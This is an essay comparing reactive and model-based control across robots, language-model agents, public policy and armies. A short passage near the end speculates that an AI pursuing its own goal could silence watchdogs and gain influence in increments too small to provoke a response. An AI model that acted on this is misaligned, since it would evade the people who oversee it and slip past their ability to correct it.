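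Conant and Ashby's paper contains a better argument for models, which doesn't depend on the theorem. They distinguish regulators that respond to an error from those that respond to its cause. A centre in a cow's brain generates heat after the cow's blood has cooled. But if ice-cold air blows past the cow, its skin senses the cold, and its blood temperature rises without falling first. The planner in the worked example responds only to errors, which is why its typical error never drops below 1. If it could sense each shock coming and knew what the shock would do, it could hold $x$ at zero. A reflex may supply that knowledge, so the argument supports foresight but doesn't require a central model.

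Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved a replacement for Conant and Ashby's theorem that covers every regulator, including simple robots and simulated creatures that seem to have no model. If an agent keeps things within acceptable limits, an observer can always interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently. This interpretation can be trivial. A doorstop, for example, satisfies the theorem with one belief that never changes. Virgo and colleagues conclude that, contrary to what Conant and Ashby thought, the result gives an engineer no reason to start by building a model.

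Wentworth found that a regulator has to keep a model in memory when four conditions hold. It must make the best possible decisions. It must use information that arrives in at least two batches, so that it has to carry something over from the first. It must have a reason to store as little information as possible. And the second batch must be able to present enough different problems that any difference in what it learned earlier could matter. The smallest memory that suffices is then the probabilities it should assign to the possible states of the system, given what it has seen. A thermostat never meets these conditions. The pump firm comes close when it decides which records to keep this year without knowing what its bank, its customers or a court will ask about next year.

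### What a general agent has to know

Recent theorems infer that an agent has a model from what it can do. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that if an agent still makes good decisions after changes in how its environment works, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model, which states what causes what and how strongly. The proof considers many mixtures of changes and finds those at which the agent's best decision switches. For example, suppose a doctor moves to a ward where the patients have already had a certain treatment. If the doctor can judge their risks correctly without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

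The theorem assumes that the agent copes with a very wide range of changes and that its decision doesn't alter the environment. The second assumption is reasonable for a diagnosis but not for a price cut. Richens and Everitt expected to be able to drop it, and a later paper cited in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) claims to have done so.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, deal with agents whose actions do change the world, and they name Brooks as their target. A world model in their sense is an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Their agent receives goals with up to $n$ stages and, for every such goal, succeeds at least $1 - \delta$ times as often as the best possible agent would. From its choices alone, anyone can then estimate each probability $P$ with an error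 of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Suppose an outcome follows an action half the time, and an agent does at least 90 per cent as well as the best possible agent. The error is at most about 0.11 if the agent can handle goals of 51 stages, and at most about 0.03 if it can handle goals of 501 stages.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a customer accepts a certain offer 30 per cent of the time. The agent must make the offer fifty times, and its first action commits it to a bet that it will get either at most $r$ acceptances or more than $r$. A good agent bets on more than $r$ when $r$ is small and switches to the other bet when $r$ reaches about 15. An observer who sees where the agent switches can infer that the probability is about 30 per cent, even if the agent has never stated or stored that number.

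Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents trained in a random artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the recovered models were still accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals. They also prove that an agent needs no such model if its goals concern only what happens immediately after its next action. The worked example loosely fits this result, since the planner that looked at every step did well with a badly wrong value of $a$.

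Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that choose partly at random. Agents that randomise must still learn the environment, although the model that an observer can extract from them is less accurate. He also shows that the result holds for agents capable of far fewer goals than the original theorem assumed.

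These theorems rule out one reading of Brooks, on which simple reactions could add up to an agent that pursues many long-term goals without ever learning how its world works. They don't affect his objection to a complete central model. Richens and colleagues prove that the information is present in the agent's choices, but they say this doesn't show the agent uses it for planning. The information could be spread across many layers that never share a memory. The model also doesn't have to cover everything. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes models that each represent a different part of the world at a different level of detail, depending on the decision at hand, and Brooks allowed maps of that kind in 1986.

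The 2025 theorem also assumes a finite world in which every state can be reached from every other and the probabilities never change, so no mistake is final and no rival learns. Richens and colleagues think agents in more realistic settings probably face even stronger constraints. That is plausible, but they have not proved it.

The theorems establish what an AI acting through markets must have learned to be generally competent, but they do not show that it can be learned. Richens and colleagues read the result as a limit on strong AI, because training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its world. Where that is infeasible, they say, the agent will have to learn some things as it acts, no faster than the world responds. The error formula also allows large errors about rare events. An agent can meet the theorem's standard and still be wrong by a factor of ten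 about something that happens once in a thousand steps. For the bank in the earlier example, that event could be the panic that closes it.

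## Does replanning answer the critique?

The obvious reply to Brooks is to keep the model and the plan, but observe the world often and replan when the plan no longer fits. Shakey's builders had already tried this in the early 1970s, and roboticists have kept returning to it. Replanning answers most of his complaints about slow robots in tidy rooms. How much it helps an agent in a market depends on what the agent can observe between plans.

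### How PLANEX chose its next step

Shakey's executor, PLANEX, could repeat steps, skip them or request a new plan. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) explains how it decided. PLANEX worked backwards from the goal, listing for each step the statements that had to be true at that point for the rest of the plan to succeed. Each list contained the step's own preconditions, plus anything later steps needed that this step would not bring about.

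Before every action, PLANEX checked these lists, starting from the end of the plan. If all the goal statements were true, it stopped. Otherwise it found the latest list that held and carried out the step that followed it. The robot therefore retried failed steps and skipped any that a lucky change had made unnecessary. If no list held, PLANEX called the planner to find a way to make one of them true.

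In Fikes's example, Shakey has to push three boxes together, and its model contains three errors. The first box is already next to the second, a box missing from the model is in the way, and a door listed as open is closed. Shakey bumps into the unknown box, backs off, photographs it and adds it to the model. It then sets out by another route, finds nothing where the first box should be, takes another picture and corrects the box's position. PLANEX then drops the step of pushing the first two boxes together. At the closed door no list holds, so the planner finds a five-step detour through a third room, which rejoins the original plan at its last step.

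Fikes calls this an "anticipated scenario", so it is evidence about the program's logic but not about how well the robot performed. The logic seems sound, but it took a lot of computation, since a theorem prover had to check the lists before each action. Fikes arranged the statements in a table so that the prover never tested the same one twice in a search. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (1972) later replaced the particular boxes and doors in a finished plan with variables, so that PLANEX could reuse the plan when something unforeseen happened.

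### Three layers and a coffeepot

PLANEX checked the state of the world between actions, which is too seldom for a robot among moving people. Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, describes the remedy that he, Jonathan Connell and Peter Bonasso reached more or less independently around 1990, which is to run three programs at the same time. The controller connects sensors to motors in a fast loop and stores almost nothing. The sequencer chooses which of the controller's behaviours to run, keeps a record of what has happened so far and handles failures. The deliberator does the slow work, such as searching for a route, while the other two keep running. James Firby's 1989 thesis contains the earliest description of the scheme, and both Gat and Bonasso built on his sequencer.

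Gat explains the division by what each program has to remember. A plan is a set of predictions, and it causes trouble when those predictions stop matching the world. He calls one symptom "running researcher syndrome", after the person who chases a robot to press its emergency stop button. Having no memory also causes trouble. Sonar pulses can glance off a smooth wall, making it seem to vanish, so it helps if the robot remembers that the wall was there a moment ago. The controller therefore keeps no lasting record, the sequencer remembers the past, and only the deliberator predicts. Gat also wanted each behaviour in the controller to detect its own failures, because the layers above cannot correct a failure unless it is reported to them.

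Gat's robot Alfred used this design at a 1993 contest. In one event it had to find and deliver a coffeepot in a maze, with an accurate map but no information about its starting position. Alfred drove to the nearest surface and followed it for two metres to confirm that it was a wall. It kept following the wall and recorded its turns. After each one, the deliberator compared the sequence with the map, until only one location matched. Alfred then searched the possible locations of the coffeepot and planned a path to the delivery point. Meanwhile, the controller ignored any sonar reading that put the wall suddenly far away, and stopped the robot if it went two metres without a plausible reading.

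Alfred was the only robot to finish that event, and one person wrote its contest code in three days. The maze didn't change, and somebody had to tell Alfred when it was near the coffeepot because it had no sensor to detect it. Even so, Alfred depended on a map and a planner. The planner was a plain exhaustive search, but the maze was small enough that it never held up the driving.

Brooks's school had meanwhile run into difficulties. Its most ambitious robot, Herbert, searched offices for drinks cans to retrieve, but Gat found no record that it ever completed a retrieval without a fault. He suspected that subsumption lacked a way to manage complexity as layers were added. Gat was defending a rival design, and he admits that Herbert's task was harder than those of the more reliable robots he compares it with. But Brooks himself had wondered how many layers a designer could add.

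*Integrating Planning and Reacting in a Heterogeneous Asynchronous Architecture*, an earlier paper on Gat's system, concedes Brooks's point about speed: "Elevator doors and oncoming trucks wait for no theorem prover." This is now standard teaching. In slides for their textbook, Poole and Mackworth (2023) tell students that perceiving, reasoning and acting in sequence is "too slow" and recommend a hierarchy of controllers.

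### Planning a few seconds ahead

Control engineers developed a tighter version of the loop, model predictive control, which oil refineries were using by the late 1970s. The controller measures the present state $x_0$ and uses a model $f$ to predict where each possible sequence of $N$ actions would lead. It chooses the sequence with the lowest total cost:

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\;\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} c(x_k,u_k)\qquad\text{where}\quad x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k)$$

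The search respects limits, such as how hard a car can brake. The controller carries out only the first action, $u_0$, of its $N$-step plan, then measures the state again and re-solves the whole problem.

The choice of $N$ matters a great deal. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres a second towards a stationary lorry, and its brakes can slow it by at most 5 metres a second each second. It needs four seconds and 40 metres to stop. The controller prefers to keep its speed, but it rejects any plan in which the car hits something within the period it looks ahead. If it looks five seconds ahead, it brakes in time. If it looks two seconds ahead, the lorry does not affect its plan until it is 40 metres away. Even then, the controller brakes only lightly, because that is enough to avoid contact for the next two seconds. By the time it calls for full braking, the car can no longer stop. Replanning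 a hundred times a second would not prevent the crash. The designer has to make the controller look further ahead or accept only plans that end with the car still able to stop.

In 1998 Gat thought that no planner was fast enough to run inside a robot's fastest control loop in realistic surroundings. He measured speed against how quickly the surroundings change, so faster computers could overturn this, and they did. In *Dynamic Locomotion in the MIT Cheetah 3 Through Convex Model-Predictive Control*, Di Carlo, Wensing and colleagues (2018) planned the forces under a four-legged robot's feet up to half a second ahead, 20 to 30 times a second, and computed each solution in under a millisecond. The robot could gallop even though their model was incomplete, treating it as a single rigid body and ignoring the weight of its legs. This supports Brooks's objection to complete models but counts against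 any general objection to planning.

### "A bit further into the future"

Brooks dismissed the early hybrids in a paragraph in 1991. He thought they suffered from the "horizon effect", a term from computer chess. A chess program that searches a fixed number of moves ahead misses a loss that lies one move beyond, and may waste moves that only postpone the loss. He wrote that the hybrids had "pushed the limitations of the reasoning system a bit further into the future".

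The car that looks two seconds ahead has this defect. But every agent has some horizon, and a purely reactive robot has the shortest, so the objection matters only if builders could not extend the horizon far enough to be useful. Brooks offered no experiment on that question, but robots from the past two years provide some evidence.

Many of them pair a slow model with a fast one. The fast one is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into movements. The slow one, usually a language model that can also interpret images, works out the steps and issues the instructions. *ABot-N1* (2026), which presents a navigation model of this type, describes the split as a central trend in robotics, driving and humanoid control. It explains the split by the very different time scales of deliberation and control, which is close to Gat's reason for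 his layers.

Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, from January 2026, describes a humanoid robot with three layers of control that run at different speeds. The top layer interprets the scene and decides the order of the steps, the middle one sets targets for every joint 200 times a second, and the bottom one keeps the robot balanced 1,000 times a second. Figure showed the robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher for four minutes, in 61 actions, without human help. This is a company's demonstration, and the announcement gives no success rate. Figure also says that most humanoids still replay motions planned in advance and fail if an object shifts, so the brittleness Brooks described persists in newer kinds of robots than the ones he criticized.

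Google DeepMind published a more informative comparison. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) reports tests on eight long household-style tasks, including packing a suitcase and sorting rubbish by rules that the robot has to look up. The action model working alone scored at most 44 per cent on a scale that gives credit for partial progress. With a reasoning model above it to plan, check progress and correct errors, the pair often scored near 80 per cent. The team also tried a general-purpose language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in the upper role and sorted the failures by cause:

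| Cause of failure | Gemini 2.5 Flash on top | Specialised reasoning model on top |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
| Ended a step too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| Movement failed | 13% | 9% |
| Total | 44.5% | 22% |

Brooks could cite the first column as support for his critique, since more than half of the failures came from the reasoning layer. The second column is harder to reconcile with it, because a better reasoner halved the failures even though the action model stayed the same.

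These systems are also weak at observing the world. The same DeepMind team found that models often took so long to judge whether a step had succeeded that the judgement was out of date when it arrived. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a successor that works out the next step while the robot is still carrying out the current one. It identifies the moment of a key event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3 per cent accuracy, but it identifies which fifth of a task the robot has reached with only 57.4 per cent accuracy. Some of those errors may be harmless, because a guess that is off by one fifth counts as wrong. But a robot that retries failed steps relies on judgements of this kind.

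In another design, the slow planning model doesn't have to watch constantly. In *Towards Long-horizon Embodied Agents with Tool-Aligned Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the action models report their progress, and the planner intervenes when a report shows that it should. The success rate on three tasks with a real robot arm rose from 16.7 to 58.3 per cent, but replanning accounts for only part of that gain because the new system also used action models trained for particular kinds of movement. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) warns that studies of reasoning models for robots mostly test them on questions away from the robot, and that their value in the whole control loop has yet to be shown.

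Brooks's advice to test in the real world has held up less well than his advice about models. Figure trained its balance layer entirely in simulation, using more than 200,000 randomised environments in parallel. Over 90 per cent of Google's test runs during development were also simulated, although the team first confirmed that simulated and real-world tests ranked models in the same order. Brooks had used a noisy simulator himself, so these projects extend his practice more than they contradict it.

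Robots can plan much further ahead than they could in 1991. According to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), Google's newest robots can handle tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions, though they still need to move faster. Brooks was right that hybrids would fail where their reasoning ran out, but wrong to treat this as a reason to ignore them. A defender could answer that he was attacking logical planners, and that the recent gains came from networks that learned about everyday objects from data. That is fair, but it limits his objection to one kind of reasoner and leaves it with little force against planning in general.

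### Agents that read their own results

A language-model agent runs the same loop without a body. The surrounding software gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a web search or a command line. The model writes an action, the software carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads, and the model writes its next action. If Brooks had asked such an agent his question about the Apple chip, it could have run the linker, read the error message and tried something else.

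*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) tested an early form of this loop on questions that a model could answer by searching Wikipedia. In samples of the model's wrong answers, invented facts accounted for 56 per cent of failures when it reasoned without searching, and none when it alternated between reasoning and searching. But 23 per cent of the failures with searching followed a search that returned nothing useful, after which the model struggled to recover, and sometimes it repeated the same thought and action repeatedly. In this test, searching prevented the false beliefs, but the model still did not reliably know what to do when it was stuck.

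Those models are now old, and agents have become much better at long tasks. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in 2025. METR later corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) gives only a lower bound of 16 hours, because METR considers longer measurements unreliable with its present tasks.

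A longer horizon alone doesn't show that agents have become better at recovering from mistakes. Suppose an agent gets 5 per cent of its steps wrong. If every error is fatal, it completes half of the tasks that take about 13 steps. If it notices and repairs 95 errors in every 100, it completes half of the tasks that take about 277 steps. An agent that never repairs anything but errs on only 0.25 per cent of its steps has the same horizon, but it would be far more brittle if something pushed its error rate back up. To tell the two apart, a tester would have to introduce faults on purpose, as Shakey's builders did with their box.

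METR's tasks are also mostly software work, with a fixed goal that a program can score. An agent usually learns within seconds whether its code runs, it can undo a bad edit, and nobody is working against it. These tasks are about as favourable as tasks can be under the four conditions of the previous section. Even so, if a colleague changes a file an hour after the agent reads it, the agent's record of that file becomes as outdated as Shakey's map.

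### What replanning cannot repair

Replanning helps only when there is new evidence to plan from. Suppose the pump firm lets an agent set its prices and make a new plan every hour, but the effect of a price cut takes six months to appear. The agent will make thousands of plans from almost the same evidence. Frequent replanning may also do harm, because orders vary by chance from week to week. If the agent changes the price after every dip, no price will last long enough for the firm to learn its effect.

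PLANEX could repeat a failed step because a robot that bumps into a box can back away from it, but some steps cannot be undone. If the pump firm mortgages its factory to pay for the price cut, its agent has to look ahead at least until the loan is due, just as the car's controller has to look ahead at least as far as its stopping distance. Predictions about rivals and customers are least reliable that far ahead. The controller's other safeguard works better for the firm, which can refuse any plan it could not survive if the price cut failed. This does not require a forecast of the rival's reply, but the firm does need to know how much it could lose, and it will have to turn down some profitable plans.

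The hardest errors to repair are in the agent's goal or categories. All three of Shakey's surprises could be represented in its model: a box in the wrong place, an extra box, and a closed door. If another team had needed the third box to stay where it was, every statement PLANEX checked would still have been true, and the robot would have pushed the box away and recorded a success. Reactive robots have the same weakness. Allen, for example, could respond only to the echoes Brooks had wired it to use.

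At the pump firm, the agent might use dealers' orders to measure the firm's market share. Dealers who expect the old price to return will fill their warehouses while the pumps are cheap. The price cut then appears to work in every report, and checking the order book more often only makes the agent more confident. The firm will discover the mistake if somebody checks how many pumps the dealers have sold.

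## What does public policy show about comprehensive plans and small steps?

Governments face the pump firm's difficulties on a larger scale, and people who study government were arguing about comprehensive planning a generation before Brooks built Allen. Charles Lindblom, a political economist at Yale, argued in *The science of "muddling" through* (1959) that officials cannot base policies on a full analysis of their goals and options, and usually do better by making small changes to existing policies. Weak cameras may explain the early robots' failures but cannot explain those of officials, so the debate Lindblom started is better evidence about organizations than the robots' record.

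### Two ways to deal with inflation

Lindblom imagines an administrator who has to set policy on inflation. The administrator could list every relevant value, such as full employment, reasonable profits and the safety of small savings, and decide how much of one is worth giving up for more of another. The administrator would then compare every possible policy, including abolishing all markets and abolishing all public controls. Alternatively, the administrator could aim to keep prices level, bear a few other goals in mind, compare a handful of policies that differ slightly from the present one, and expect to repeat the process after seeing the results. Lindblom calls the full analysis the root method, because it starts from fundamentals every time, and the small comparisons the branch method, because they build on present policy.

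One of Lindblom's reasons was that human capacity is limited. In *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures*, Lindblom (1961) points out that the federal budget ran to 2,000 pages, with many thousands more of committee hearings, and doubts that any committee could make all the comparisons involved. Dividing the work among departments helps only partly, because somebody still has to coordinate them, subordinates hide awkward facts, and each department develops its own aims. He quotes Charles Hitch, an economist at the RAND Corporation, who thought a simple model could capture most of what matters in directing traffic on the George Washington Bridge, but only an "almost trivial" part of what matters in a major foreign-policy decision.

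Small steps require less knowledge. If two school budgets differ only in class size, officials need to predict only the effects of class size. They also know most about policies close to the one they are running. Suppose they know how some result responds to a slight change in policy, and they extrapolate in a straight line. If the real effect follows a smooth curve, the error in their forecast for a step of length $d$ is about

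$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,|c|\,d^2$$

where $c$ measures how sharply the curve bends. A step ten times as long produces an error about a hundred times as large. Officials who cover the same distance in ten steps, and measure the result after each one, never have to deal with more than about a hundredth of that error at a time. This works only if the curve is smooth and the results are visible before the next step.

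Another reason was that people disagree about values. One citizen wants lower taxes for their own sake, while another wants them only as a means to full employment. An election doesn't settle the question, because people often vote for a candidate despite some of the candidate's policies. But two officials can agree on a sales tax without agreeing on what it is for. Lindblom adds that even one person often discovers what they value by choosing. A car buyer may not think about looks until they see two cars side by side.

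Lindblom also thought that other people would correct what an official overlooks. In his example, a president proposes a large highway programme to serve defence, traffic and economic growth, and ignores its effects on toll roads, people's homes and church attendance. Representatives of the states and the toll roads object in Congress, which modifies the plan. Years later, churchmen notice that too many people are driving on Sundays and act on it, perhaps without connecting the problem to the highways. Lindblom called this process partisan mutual adjustment. Pal (2011) recounts in *Assessing incrementalism* that Lindblom believed every important interest has a watchdog.

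That is the weakest of his reasons. The highway story shows how neglected interests could be heard, but not how often they are. The people who suffer most may be poorly organized or not yet born, and protests may start too late to save a neighbourhood from demolition.

In *Still Muddling, Not Yet Through* (1979), Lindblom conceded that mutual adjustment worked poorly on the largest questions, such as the distribution of wealth and the power of corporations, because business had too much influence over which issues people discussed. He also distinguished a politics of small steps from analysis that openly leaves things out, two ideas his readers had confused. He argued that nobody can fully analyse a complex problem, even with modern computers, so analysts should choose their simplifications deliberately instead of pretending to be complete. He also denied that small steps have to be slow.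 A programme that grows by 5 per cent a year doubles in about 14 years, which may be sooner than a divided legislature would agree to double it in one vote.

Bendor (2015), in *Incrementalism*, judges that Lindblom's case against full analysis has held up well. Critics have mostly objected to his alternative.

### When a small step teaches nothing

The political scientist Yehezkel Dror replied in 1964 in *Muddling Through—"Science" or Inertia?* He argued that small steps suit a government only if its present policies are broadly satisfactory and its problems and means of dealing with them change little from year to year. Last year's policy offers little guidance when a new disease arrives, for example. If cases double every three days, officials who change the rules slightly and wait two weeks to see the effect will have about 25 times as many cases if the change made little difference.

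A government in a desperate position has less to lose from a bad large change, so it can reasonably accept a larger error, even though, as Lindblom's defenders can answer, a bad starting point doesn't show which change to make. Dror's other charge, that Lindblom gave officials an excuse for inertia, is less persuasive. *Lindblom's lament* attributes the shortage of change to the pull of the status quo, which later research on political institutions and psychology explains without blaming the branch method.

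The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, father of the softbot researcher Oren Etzioni, proposed a compromise in 1967 called mixed scanning. He illustrated it with a weather-monitoring system that has two cameras, one that covers the whole sky in little detail and another that examines the places where the first has found something. *Mixed Scanning Model of Decision Making in Organizations* (Etzioni, 2016) defines it as a hierarchy in which fundamental decisions set the direction and incremental decisions prepare for them or work out their details. The robots with separate programs for planning and control divide their work in much the same way.

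*Mixed-Scanning Revisited* (Etzioni, 1999) uses the example of the Truman Doctrine, the American decision after the Second World War to contain the Soviet Union. Etzioni argues that nobody can understand the many small American decisions in Greece, Turkey and Iran without knowing about this basic decision. This is a good argument against the view that policy consists only of small steps. But by his account, policymakers chose among three broad options, which is far from comparing every possible policy. They could contain the Soviet Union, let it expand, or try to free the countries it controlled. Etzioni admits that mixed scanning has led to many applications but very little empirical research, so there is little evidence that officials who use it do better.

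Schulman (1975), in *Nonincremental Policy Making*, argues that some undertakings, such as manned space exploration, are indivisible. Doing part of the work doesn't achieve part of the goal, so no mixture of small steps will succeed. Suppose a programme achieves nothing until it spends 100 million dollars a year, and a cautious government starts at 5 million and adds 5 million every year. The programme will fail for nineteen years before it has any success, and a government that judged each step by the results of the last would give up long before then.

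Apollo's engineers worked in steps, and NASA flew a series of missions to test the equipment and manoeuvres before anyone landed. But they could not deliver a little of the benefit early to show Congress that more money would bring more. Apollo therefore supports testing each step in the real world but counts against letting the public results of each step decide the next. It also suited a large commitment unusually well, because the goal was clear and the moon does not react to attempts to reach it. Later politicians have borrowed the model for goals without those advantages. *Are Moonshots Giant Leaps of Faith?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, lists the wars on cancer of Presidents Nixon and Obama among Apollo's descendants.

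Ian Lustick, another political scientist, accepted much of Lindblom's criticism of full analysis but asked when small steps would work badly. In *Explaining the Variable Utility of Disjointed Incrementalism* (1980), he argued that the value of small steps depends on the task, and that thresholds and delayed effects can make them misleading. A lake illustrates both. A council that lets farms drain a little more fertiliser into a shallow lake each year may see clear water every summer until algae take over. Returning to the previous year's rules often will not clear the water, because the algae block the light that plants on the bottom need. Each increase looked safe and reversible when it was made, so an official with a crude model of how lakes work would have stopped sooner than one with excellent records of this lake.

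### What budgets do

Lindblom claimed that governments mostly take small steps, as well as that they should, and budgets offer a way to check. In the simplest version of his theory, this year's budget is last year's plus a random adjustment:

$$P_t = P_{t-1} + e_t$$

Jones and Baumgartner (2005) explain that the yearly changes should then roughly follow a bell curve, because sums of many independent influences tend to. Most changes would be moderate, and very large ones would almost never occur.

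In *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets*, Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues (2009) compared budget changes in several Western democracies and found many tiny changes, few moderate ones, and far more very large ones than a bell curve would predict. They described the large changes with a power function, in which the share of changes bigger than $x$ is proportional to $x^{-b}$, so a smaller $b$ means more very large changes. For example, if one change in 22 is bigger than 20 per cent, a bell curve centred on zero would put about one in 16,000 above 40 per cent, while a power function with a $b$ of 2 would put one in 88 above it.

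Researchers in this field also use a statistic called L-kurtosis, which a few freak values distort less than they distort ordinary kurtosis. To calculate it, draw four changes at random, put them in order from $x_1$ to $x_4$, and average over all such draws:

$$\tau_4 = \frac{\tfrac14\,E\big[(x_4-x_1)-3(x_3-x_2)\big]}{\tfrac12\,E\,|y_1-y_2|}$$

The denominator is half the average gap between two changes, $y_1$ and $y_2$, drawn at random. $\tau_4$ is 0 if changes are spread evenly over a range and about 0.12 if they follow a bell curve. Budgets with many near-zero changes and a few huge ones have a higher $\tau_4$, because the middle two of any four changes are usually close together while the outer two are sometimes very far apart.

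The power function is less certain than the general shape. Poliscidata's *Why Log-Log Plots Mislead* summarises a 2020 paper in which Fatke, Breunig and Jones, two of whom worked on the 2009 study, warn against inferring a power law from a graph with logarithmic scales. Other distributions with many extreme values can look almost as straight on such a graph. Epp and Baumgartner (2015) also note that the evidence comes almost entirely from Western democracies.

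The usual explanation is that governments can attend to only a few problems at a time. If an agency's needs grow by 2 per cent of its budget every year, but the legislature acts only when the backlog reaches 20 per cent, the agency gets no increase for nine years and a 20 per cent rise in the tenth. Jones and colleagues think this general pattern probably comes from how people and organizations process information, while the differences between countries match differences in their institutions.

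Evidence from longer periods gives some support to both Lindblom and his critics. In *An Integrated Theory of Budgetary Politics and Some Empirical Tests*, Jones, Zalányi and Érdi (2014) found three periods between 1791 and 2010 in which American government spending grew by a steady proportion, as a theory of small steps predicts. The periods were separated by breaks that they associate with wars or economic collapse. This makes Lindblom's description incomplete, because governments that put off adjusting often end up adjusting all at once. The findings do not show whether the large changes were wiser than the small ones.

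### Forests and villages

*Seeing Like a State* (1998), by the Yale political scientist and anthropologist James Scott, collects cases of large plans that failed. In one, from the late eighteenth century onwards, foresters in Prussia and Saxony wanted a steady income from timber. They described a forest by the amount of saleable wood it contained, which they calculated from tables for a standard tree. Then they replanted the land to match the description, with Norway spruce of the same age in straight rows and no undergrowth. Brooks refused to simplify a room in this way to fit his robot's model.

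The first crop of spruce grew very well. The second grew noticeably worse, and this became clear only about a century after planting began. The old mixed forest had built up the soil that fed the first crop, but foresters had left the soil out of their tables because nobody sold it. Later foresters tried to replace what was missing by putting up nesting boxes for birds and having schoolchildren raise ant colonies.

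In Tanzania, between 1973 and 1976, Julius Nyerere's government moved at least five million people into planned villages, many of them along roads, where officials could reach them with schools, clinics and instructions. The planners knew much less about local soils, water and firewood than the farmers, who had learned about them from long experience. Many people now lived far from their fields, and some did as little as the officials would accept or went back when they could. Food production fell and the country had to import grain, although a drought was partly responsible.

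Scott thought the worst disasters required simplified descriptions combined with officials who had great confidence in scientific planning, a state willing to use force, and a society too weak to resist. This gives some support to Lindblom's belief in watchdogs, since the Tanzanian farmers had the knowledge that the planners lacked but no safe way to make them use it.

The main weakness of Scott's book is that he chose failures, so his cases can show how a plan goes wrong but not how often plans do. The World Health Organization's campaign against smallpox, for instance, succeeded with one distant goal and a central staff, and the last natural case occurred in 1977. Its managers kept the goal but shifted from vaccinating whole populations towards finding outbreaks and vaccinating the people around them. Scott himself credits official statistics with helping the American Centers for Disease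 Control to detect new diseases early. In *Beyond "the State" and Failed Schemes* (2005), the anthropologist Tania Murray Li objected instead to Scott's picture of a single state looking down on local people, because the officials, experts and villagers who carry out a scheme are closely involved with one another and often bargain over it.

The four conditions separate these cases better than the size of the plan does:

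| Case | Speed of change | When results showed | Could officials undo it? | Did others respond? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small budget change | Slow in most years | Often within a few years | Usually | Yes, openly, through lobbying |
| Apollo | Slow | Tests early, public benefit late | No, once the money was gone | The moon did not, Congress could |
| Spruce forests | Slow | After about a century | Only over decades | No opponent, but the soil declined |
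| Tanzanian villages | New conditions every season | From the first harvests | With difficulty | Yes, by evasion |

Apollo and Tanzania's resettlement of people into villages were both ambitious plans with deadlines. Apollo's managers could learn most of what they needed to know from tests before risking a landing. Tanzanian officials moved millions of people within a few years, too quickly to learn much from the early villages, and the villagers had reasons to hide what they were doing.

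### What would more analysis and patience change?

An AI would escape some of the limits that Lindblom described. It could read a 2,000-page budget and the hearings, remember both, and compare far more options than a committee can. It could also notice before any church leader that a highway plan will reduce church attendance. Lindblom's argument from the limited reading capacity of officials is therefore less convincing now.

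His argument about information has held up better. If the Prussian foresters had only their tables, more analysis would not have helped them understand the soil, although a more curious analyst might have asked why old forests stay fertile and set aside some plots to find out. More analysis also would not have helped the Tanzanian planners learn what farmers had never written down. An AI could interview five million farmers, which no ministry could do, but farmers who expected the government to move them would have had good reason to lie.

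An AI working for a government cannot settle by computation how much unemployment is worth a given fall in inflation, because citizens disagree and many of them will not know their own view until they see the choices. An AI pursuing a goal of its own has no such disagreement to settle, so Lindblom's second reason, disputed values, no longer limits its planning. But it faces resistance from everyone who wants something else, including the watchdogs that correct a government's mistakes. If it silences them, it also loses their warnings.

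Patience helps most when a policy has to pass a threshold before it works, or when its effects are delayed. Elected officials seldom fund a programme through nineteen years of failure, and few people run century-long experiments. An AI that kept its goal for that long could do both. It would still need a model to predict success in the twentieth year, since a programme that is about to succeed can look the same until then as one that never will. Waiting also works only if conditions stay stable, so a century-long trial of spruce is of limited use if the climate has changed by the end.

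A patient AI could also try to gain influence in steps too small to provoke anyone. Lindblom's arithmetic supports this strategy, because changes of 5 per cent a year add up quickly. The budget evidence is a reason for caution, although the comparison is loose. Institutions sometimes ignore a growing problem for years and then respond to all of it at once, and an AI that had learned only from the years of inaction would have little idea how far it could go before they responded.

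## What do armies' experiences show about central control?

Lindblom's officials dealt with lobbyists and legislators, but a military commander plans against an enemy who is trying to make the plan fail. Armies have argued for two centuries about how much a headquarters should decide. Their experience provides evidence about central control of thousands of units, which Brooks's robots could not provide.

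### Orders that leave the method open

Under mission command, a commander tells subordinates the purpose of an operation and the limits they must respect, and lets them choose the means. Suppose a battalion has orders to hold a bridge so that the division can cross the river on Thursday. If the enemy blows up the bridge on Wednesday, officers who know the purpose can look for another crossing, while officers who were given only a list of positions to occupy will stay in them.

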